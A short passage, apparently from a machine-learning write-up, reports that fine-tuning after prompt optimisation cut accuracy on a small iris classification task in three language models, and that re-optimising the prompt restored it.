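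These experiments used between 50 and 1,000 training examples. The iris task had the fewest, and fine-tuning after prompt optimisation lowered its accuracy in all three models, from 79.3% to 44.0% in Llama-3-8B, for example. Optimising the prompt again brought it back to 79.3%. The test set contained only 50 flowers, but the result is reason enough for a team with 20 examples to keep its best prompt as a baseline that any fine-tuned model must beat.
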